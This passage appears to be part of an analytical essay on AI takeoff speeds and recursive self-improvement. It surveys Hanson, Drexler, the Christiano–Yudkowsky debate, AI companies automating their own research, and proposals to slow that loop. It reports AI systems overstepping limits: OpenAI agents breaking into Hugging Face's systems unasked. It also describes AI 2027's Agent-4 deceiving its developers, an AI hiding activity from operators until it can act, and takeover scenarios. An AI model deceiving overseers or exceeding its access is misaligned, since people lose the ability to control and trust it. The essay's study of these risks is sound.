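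The growth curves show only total output, though, so they would look the same if one company produced all of it. Fast growth also widens any lead. If the economy doubled every two weeks, a rival that started two months late would be about one-twentieth the size of the leader. Hanson's claim that the gains would spread therefore has to depend on trade and leaks, which would have to work within weeks rather than decades.

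### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepted in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could automate AI research and that progress could then accelerate. But he denied that this requires a self-improving agent, meaning a single system that pursues its own goals and redesigns itself.

Drexler started from the separate jobs that make up AI development, each of which a company can automate separately. For example, one system might search for better network designs, a second might clean training data, and a third might test finished models. A better design from the first would make the next version of the second more accurate, cleaner data would improve the next version of the third, and better testing would help people choose among designs. This loop is recursive, and it would speed up as more of its steps were automated.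 But no system in it has to rewrite itself or have any goal beyond finishing its own job.

Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services". A service in this sense does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Together the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services on request. If people still built such an agent, other systems would already have comparable abilities, and people could use some of them to watch and contain it. Yudkowsky's worry about the first system's goals would apply much less, because no system would be first in the sense he meant, with abilities far beyond all others.

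Deep learning has only partly matched this picture. Drexler expected many systems, each trained for its own task, but developers found that one large model trained on almost everything could translate, write code and summarise documents, often better than the specialists it replaced. They also increasingly give such models long, loosely specified jobs, because customers who want a finished product would rather not direct many separate services. But companies run many copies of a model on separate tasks, and people and software outside the model do much of the work of improving it, which looks more like Drexler's loop than like Eurisko rewriting its own rules.

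Drexler's argument is about how AI systems are organised, not who owns them. One company could own every service in the loop and keep all the gains. To conclude that many would share the gains, one still needs Hanson's reasons for expecting trade and imitation, or some other reason why rivals would keep up.

### Why Christiano's slow takeoff is fast

Christiano made the most influential recent case for gradual change in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he predicted this, and also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

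| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 20 years (roughly the recent rate) | 3.5% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how sudden the slow case could be. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly and its output triples every year. In the table below, human output stays at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
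|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output then doubles again in the fifth year, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Yet someone living through it would have noticed little unusual before the third year. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI had added only about an eighth to the economy, and the takeoff would count as fast.

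In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano argues that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, somebody will be able to build a slightly worse one, which would still be very useful, so people would pay for it. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half that sum for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect six months of enormous profits. A rival could likewise have bought a large military advantage earlier and for less. On this view, the most powerful system arrives in a world that its predecessors have already changed, where many competitors are rich and alert. Christiano therefore thinks the main disagreement is about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI, and much less about what happens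 afterwards.

Most technologies develop gradually. The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives guns as an example. The fifteenth-century arquebus did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower and less accurate, and later guns fixed these faults one at a time. The essay gives two kinds of exception. Aeroplanes went quickly from impossible to possible, partly because so few people were working on them that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons jumped because of physics, since a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. Thousands of well-paid researchers now work on AI, so the first explanation mostly doesn't apply to it. Someone who expects AI to jump therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence has a threshold, as a chain reaction does.

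Christiano argued that self-improvement is not such a reason, though it looks like one. If human researchers double the capability of AI in about a year, AI should begin to contribute more to AI progress than they do when it too takes about a year. It would be odd for AI to overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, because a slower version would have done so sooner. Similarly, he said, if a system could go from modest to overwhelming ability in a day, one that could do it in a month should have existed years earlier and would have done it first.

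This allows for a very short final phase. Christiano imagined doubling times that fall from twelve months to six and then to three. If they kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 months), which would be an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense. He argued that there would first be some years in which people could see AI speeding up its own development.

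### Yudkowsky's replies in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript of online chats in which Yudkowsky goes through *Takeoff Speeds* section by section and then argues with Christiano directly. Much of it is bad-tempered, but several replies are good.

Yudkowsky mostly granted that weaker versions come first, but denied that their effects are proportionately weaker. An earlier system may contain 95 per cent of the ideas in a later one and have far less than 10 per cent of its impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its activity from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, whereas one that could hide all of it might act. A small gain in ability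 could therefore completely change an AI's behaviour.

Christiano had written that mediocre self-improvers would come before great ones. Yudkowsky returned to his reactor comparison and replied that "before" might mean a month or an hour earlier.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a sudden jump was that chimpanzees share most of our brain design but can't build any part of a spaceship. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability. AI companies constantly select for usefulness, and would take such an easy gain as soon as it appeared. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to have a sales department. Its sales would leap once it opened one, but few companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the best example without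 giving any positive reason to expect smooth progress. In his view, evolution had still shown that a modest change to a brain can produce a vast range of new abilities, whatever it was selecting for.

Christiano has the stronger argument on whether the chimpanzee case carries over to AI, because developers test their systems on thousands of useful tasks and notice when something works. But his argument depends on developers exploring the right approaches. Yudkowsky pointed out that even in a booming industry, the key advance could come from an approach on which nobody had yet spent much. Plenty of firms were investing in better software when DeepMind, a London AI company, built its Go program AlphaGo, but hardly any of them were building anything like it.

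His other main objection was to using world output as the measure. He said regulators and officials hold back most of the growth that better technology would allow. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day and then wait much longer for permission to sell it. He expected that AI could become lethal before it overcame those barriers, with world growth staying near 5 per cent until everyone died. Christiano replied that some countries would let people build factories, solar panels, robots and data centres even if others refused. Both could be partly right, and if a takeoff failed Christiano's test because of planning law, that wouldn't show that AI's abilities had improved suddenly.

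Christiano's argument for gradual change assumes that developers use each new system about as soon as it becomes useful. He had predicted a stage at which AI doubles the speed of the whole research effort, bottlenecks included. When Yudkowsky asked what would follow if a human gatekeeper always held up the process, Christiano conceded that his prediction would then be wrong. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds, because they would start using all the unused ability at once.

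### Which disagreements could anyone check?

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's expectation of smooth progress in separate specialities. GPT-3 is the strongest evidence of the three, since a single model handled a wide range of language tasks. AlphaGo is weaker evidence. Christiano attributed its leap to the change from lone programmers to a large laboratory with far more money, which can happen only once in a given field.

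He also complained that nobody should claim vindication without having said beforehand what would count against him. The two men had trouble finding something to bet on. Christiano expected the value of AI to grow steadily in many industries. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by either stagnation or a leap, and his most distinctive predictions concerned a moment after which nobody would be alive to settle a bet. Still, the conversation produced a few forecasts that one can now compare with events.

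Christiano guessed that Codex, a then-new OpenAI model for writing code, would be worth less than $10 million a year at first and that its value would then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stalled for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. Coding assistants did improve version by version, as Christiano expected, but much faster than he guessed. His guess implied a value below $320 million a year after five doublings, and companies now sell billions of dollars' worth of coding assistants a year.

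Christiano expected spending on AI research to climb from around $10 billion a year into the trillions before the most extreme changes. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. This is a large move towards what Christiano forecast, though it falls short of trillions and isn't the same as research spending.

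Christiano did worse on Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. He thought that competitors would erode its large markup and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia kept its high margins and became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The mistake matters because Christiano's wider argument relies on competition to wear down leads. Yudkowsky had remarked at the time that such a markup didn't fit the world Christiano described.

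Later in 2021 they found a question on which their forecasts differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached a gold-medal score. This modestly favours Yudkowsky's forecast, since he had also thought the result unlikely. It also concerns how fast AI improves while people are in charge, and both men can accept being surprised about that without changing their views on self-improvement.

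The most direct test is whether world output grows by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. It hasn't happened yet, but that doesn't favour either man, because both expected ordinary growth for a while.

### Where Hanson and Christiano ended up

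Hanson still holds his view of history. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* again puts the next transition within roughly the next century, with the economy doubling every month or faster within five years. It adds that the new mode might last only a year or so before something else replaced it. But Hanson has come to expect slower progress in AI itself than many other forecasters do. In a later debate on AI risk, he said that he tracks the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and that people might well still be better at some jobs in 2100.

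That measure suits his theory, in which growth takes off when machines replace labour in general. It would give little warning of Yudkowsky's scenario, because AI could take over the work of a few thousand AI researchers without noticeably changing the share of jobs it does across the whole economy. Hanson also repeated that small parts of the world rarely outgrow the rest for long unless they trade with it. This is true of cities and countries, but early humans outgrew the other apes without offering them anything in exchange.

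Christiano defended gradual change in the debate but was never certain of it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that in 2022 he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

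## The view that AI companies are already entering a feedback loop

Christiano expected some years in which people could see AI speeding up its own development. Many people at the leading AI companies think those years have begun. They picture a company that runs thousands of copies of its best model as researchers and engineers, uses their work to train a better model, and then gives the next round of work to copies of the new model. The self-improving system is then the whole company, including its staff, chips and money.

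### From an idea to the next model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes this loop from inside the company, which makes the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals.

A round of the feedback loop starts with an idea, such as a better way to filter training data. Claude now helps produce so many ideas that Anthropic's staff can't pursue them all. People decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and their advantage over Claude is clearest in these decisions.

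Claude already matches or beats skilled people at running an experiment on a small model if someone else has set the goal and the measure of success. It can also run longer projects. In a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, and got much further than two human researchers had. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

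Changes that work go into the company's shared code. A separate copy of Claude checks them for bugs, and people review them too. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

Then the company trains the new model, which can take months. Claude helps keep the machines running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and within about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible. People still decide when to start a large run, how much to spend on it and whether the finished model is fit to use. Once they approve the new model, the company uses it to help develop the next one.

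The steps that don't speed up limit the whole loop, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes over nine-tenths of the work in each round and does it ten times as fast. The round then takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so progress is about five times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining tenth would limit the speed-up to ten times. To go faster, the company would have to hand over some of the judgement or shorten the training runs.

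### Three types of intelligence explosion

AI could also take over work outside the AI company. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves the software used to build AI. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots produce more chips, which eventually means automating the factories and everything that supplies them. The three types of explosion come from adding these loops one at a time.

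| Type of explosion | What AI improves | What it has to wait for | Who would probably gain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Experiments and training runs | One company or country |
| AI technology | Software and chip design | Factories to make each new design | Presumably the AI company and the few firms that make advanced chips |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and the number of chips | New factories, machines and power supplies | Many countries and industries |

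A software explosion could happen on chips that one company already has, so nobody outside the company would need to cooperate or even know about it. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and factories in many places, and their owners could demand a share. It would start more slowly, but Davidson and colleagues think it could eventually become very fast, even if software progress had stalled long before.

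The software type is the most similar to seed AI. Its obvious weakness is that training runs are long, which seems to set a minimum time for each round. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, another Forethought paper, argues that the runs could get shorter as progress speeds up, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

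80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that Davidson's best guess in March 2025 was that the loop would fit three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year. This would put governments under great strain, but it is far slower than the takeoff of days or hours that Yudkowsky described in 2001.

### The mechanism of *AI 2027*

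Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three other co-authors in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story of the software loop at an invented company, OpenBrain, whose models take over more and more of its research.

AI 2027 measures the loop with a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 3 means that the company makes as much progress in one month as its human staff alone would make in three. OpenBrain's first research model, Agent-1, gives a multiplier of 1.5, and Agent-2 raises it to 3. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because coding was just one of the things limiting research. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed and are also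 better researchers than any person. They make roughly a year's algorithmic progress each week. Even this is little progress for so much labour, because the copies all have to share the same chips for their experiments.

China has meanwhile stolen one of the earlier models and is only months behind. OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and a small committee must decide whether to continue. In one ending the committee continues, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other it slows down and replaces Agent-4 with a system that people can understand better, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power. The story therefore contains all four links in the dominance claim, although the developer is an ordinary company with a shortage of chips.

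The authors chose 2027 as a plausible year for these events, though some of them expected a later date even then. In December 2025 they published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected a smaller speed-up from AI that could automate only part of the work. In April 2026, after AI agents had improved faster than forecast, they moved their dates earlier. The December change is more interesting because it concerns the early rounds of the loop, which companies say they are in now.

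### The case from inside the companies

Favaro and Clark write that fully autonomous self-improvement hasn't arrived and is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Their main argument is that big ideas in AI research, such as the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now very good at this. Anthropic therefore expects progress to keep compounding even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, because each researcher will direct far more work.

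A company that automates the routine part of its research gets one large speed-up, which does not by itself create a feedback loop. The work that has not been automated then limits how fast the research can go (Amdahl's law). For the gains to compound, each new model has to take over more of that work or let the company do more with its chips. Anthropic does suggest that "research taste" may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. Its evidence for this is early, and it sells the model it is assessing. When researchers had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge usually preferred the latest model's suggestion to theirs, but it seldom did so when the researchers had chosen well.

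Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, which it thinks unlikely, progress stalls because judgement can't be scaled up or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which it believes is probably where we are heading, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction and judge the results. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the supply of computing power determines how fast progress goes. Even then, Anthropic expects daily life to change more slowly than AI research, because greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. In the 2008 picture, by contrast, a system that improved itself fast enough would soon be free of such delays.

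In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) made a similar case. The group behind it extends well beyond Anthropic and includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Clark himself. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the company researchers signed in a personal capacity.

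They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress in months or less. In GovAI's summary of the paper, their argument rests largely on the size of the research workforce. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced models. If AI could do all of this research, companies could add the equivalent of millions more researchers by making copies, and each better successor would enlarge the workforce again. According to the summary, preliminary evidence suggests the loop "could" overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate.

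*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the pioneers call the explosion far from certain and name shortages of computing power and slow training runs among the things that might prevent it. Both obstacles would limit how much a million researchers could speed up progress. If they share a fixed supply of chips, they can't run a million times as many experiments, which is why the multipliers in *AI 2027* are much smaller than the increase in labour.

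GovAI warns that new abilities, such as ones that make pandemics or cyberattacks easier to cause, might arrive faster than society could adapt to them. People might have too little oversight of automated research to notice that a system was escaping their control. A modest lead might become a decisive one, and even the prospect of that could start an international conflict. GovAI wants governments to put auditors inside the companies and to require reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing. It also wants ways to limit or stop dangerous experiments, and emergency plans in case these limits fail.

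Reporting matters more if companies keep their best research systems to themselves, because the public would then judge the state of AI from outdated models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of 25 researchers expected companies to keep these systems internal.

### Slowing the loop

Policy for a hard takeoff concentrates on the first system's goals, since there would be no time for anything else. But governments could slow a feedback loop that runs through companies, training runs and chip orders. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that governments and the companies should slow it.

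Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He had opposed slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Present models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how to prevent it, and Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

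He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

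The evaluators come first because a promise to slow down does little if rivals can't check it. Anthropic had explained in June that companies can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continues may take the lead. If one company paused alone, the main effect would be to change which company was ahead.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on the first step, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) but complained that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly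 to protect trade secrets.

Governments have done less. Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which favours outside checks but is voluntary. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. At the United Nations, however, Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI, InfoCom reported. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto Romero. The charge had some basis, since Amodei also wanted tighter limits on advanced chip sales to China.

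On 30 November, Amodei called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

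Such a wait has little effect while each model takes months to build, but it would matter if the loop sped up. With a 14-day wait, a company could pass research from one generation of models to the next at most 26 times a year, and with a 90-day wait only four times. The wait wouldn't limit how much better each generation was than the last.

Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

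Some critics doubted that the industry should be designing its own restraints. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam said that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would shut out newcomers, and that nobody had explained how to keep the regulator honest. Others thought the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control.

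### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, thinks much of this debate confuses two different things. He made this objection in November 2026 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and said the views were his own and not his employer's.

Ball calls recursion weak when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. He calls recursion strong when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. He knows of no historical case of this, since even people don't design better brains for their children.

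Ball wrote shortly after METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. He accepted this as good evidence of weak recursion but suspected that human researchers were specifying most of the tasks, following objectives set by human managers. METR was confident that larger training runs didn't explain the acceleration, but Ball replied that companies had also hugely increased the computing power that runs their AI researchers. On his reading, the loop's speed is limited by how much computing power the companies can pay for.

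Ball takes the danger seriously. He supports laws to stop companies from handing control of AI development to AI, as well as embedded evaluators, safety audits and the disclosure of worrying incidents. He expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. The same abilities could yield new medicines and materials, and companies already rely on AI to watch other AI and to do safety research.

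His distinction is useful, and the evidence fits the weak kind better. In January 2026 the Georgetown research centre CSET had already noted in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI-assisted research as the start of Good's intelligence explosion, while others compare it to the change from paper to spreadsheets.

The best reply is that weak recursion can cause much of the trouble without ever becoming strong. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that automation may speed up AI's abilities relative to safety research, to a company's own deliberations and to society's power to respond. This would be a problem even if a person approved every experiment. Nor does growth need full autonomy in order to run away. In the economic model of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher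 output pays for still more research. If sales of AI pay for the next batch of chips, then the money that Ball treats as an outer limit is partly a product of the loop. (This would not count as self-sustaining acceleration in the sense used here, because the supply of chips is growing.)

The two kinds may also be hard to tell apart from inside a company. Managers could go on approving research plans long after they had stopped being able to judge them. Ball wants people to keep control in fact as well as in name, so he needs a way to tell when they have lost it. The evaluators whom he and Amodei both support are the obvious people to check.

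They still disagree about whether to slow the loop before that happens. A waiting period that exempts safety work, like Anthropic's, answers part of Ball's objection. But Ball also notes that research meant to make AI safer can make it more capable, so a company could avoid the wait by calling its experiments safety research.

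## The view that AI will spread like earlier technologies

Even if AI companies learned to do several years of research in one, hospitals, law firms and factories might take decades to make full use of the results. This delay is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to bring profound changes too, but over decades, with people and organisations deciding how to use it.

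### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that accounts of AI progress tend to combine. The programming examples below come from the slides for Narayanan's talk on the essay.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | Scarce ideas and computing power |
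| Innovation | Firms turn the method into products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Learning new habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, customs and laws adjust | Software tailored closely to each user | Reorganising work and changing rules |

A tool that does well in the laboratory can fail at the second stage. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on the doctor's diagnosis.

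The need for safety also slows product development. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But each new version has to be safe enough for real roads, and the process has taken more than twenty years.

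The essay bases its last two stages on the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. Almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it saved little. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they were hired and trained.

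This is why the two men give self-improvement so little space. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they argue that an AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. Even if a model became much better at medicine overnight, a new drug would still need a trial with patients and a regulator's approval. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They must mean something stronger than using AI to help develop AI, because the 2025 essay already notes that AI developers rely heavily on it.

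### Power rather than intelligence

Writers on superintelligence often place a mouse, a chimpanzee, a person and a future AI on a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think society should care about power instead, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI alone with people using AI, and they doubt that AI alone would be much more capable at most real work.

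Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people lose control only if growing capability first gives an AI system great power. Yudkowsky and Bostrom doubt that anyone could prevent that, so they concentrate on the system's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent it by giving each system access only to what its task requires, auditing it, monitoring it while it runs, and building in cut-outs that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They expect such supervision to become a growing part of human work. They also think firms would test a system on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it.

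Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, but their own example of chess shows a weakness in this comparison. A person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it recommends. If military planning or AI research turned out to be like chess in this respect, people could remain formally in charge while contributing nothing. Their argument depends on most important tasks being unlike chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

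Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to bring people to the limit of forecasting skill. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that they meant trained teams with data and software, which they said already come close to the limit set by chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues have since found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This seems to count against the prediction but doesn't quite refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2025 that small gifts to charity are a poor test, since people often give willingly. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the prediction depend on a kind of persuasion that researchers can't easily study, because they can't ethically talk people into serious harm.

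### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that the methods could improve that fast. He grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, but says no one has given good reason to expect self-improving systems to keep accelerating until they are many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

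Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. Thorstad points out that sharply accelerating growth often flattens out. A 1960 paper extended the trend in world population and got an infinite number of people by 2026, but the actual figure is a little over eight billion. Hanson's history is a partial reply, since the growth rate of the world economy has jumped more than a hundredfold before. Many of today's forecasters also predict much less than Bostrom's model does. Chan, Winter and colleagues, for example, warn of years of progress in months, a claim that needs less evidence than a thousandfold rise in intelligence.

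**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Bostrom had used this doubling to suggest that progress becomes easier as systems improve, but he assumed that the effort behind it stayed roughly constant, and Thorstad is right that it didn't.

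The best reply is that the chips did keep improving. An eighteenfold increase in research effort over 43 years is only about 7 per cent a year, and a company that can copy its AI researchers could increase its effort much faster. Thorstad answers that AI researchers would face the same increasingly difficult problems, and that even a small decline in productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. The argument therefore depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, which economists have tried to estimate.

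**Physical limits apply.** Putting more transistors into the same area makes chips harder to power and cool, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar limits. That must be true, but it doesn't establish how close those limits are. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a single advanced AI chip, so physics allows much more efficient thinking than present hardware achieves. Companies can also buy more chips or find better algorithms without shrinking transistors. His argument is therefore stronger against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude than against a burst of a few years.

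**More computing power need not mean proportionally more intelligence.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

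Whether those steps are equal depends on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are designed so that every 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR now has a candidate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. This length rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to roughly three and a half hours for GPT-5 in 2025. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. However, spending on chips and research also grew exponentially over those years. METR's measure therefore fits Thorstad's request, but it does not show that progress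 would keep speeding up if outside inputs stopped growing.

### When a bottleneck can be removed

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which also limits the feedback loop inside an AI company. For example, a 100-day job might have 90 days of work that AI can speed up and 10 that it can't, where each step has to wait for the one before.

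| Change | Days needed | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI does its 90 days of work ten times faster | 9 + 10 = 19 | 5.3 times |
| AI does its work instantly | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 times |
| Ten times faster, and people drop half of the other steps | 9 + 5 = 14 | 7.1 times |
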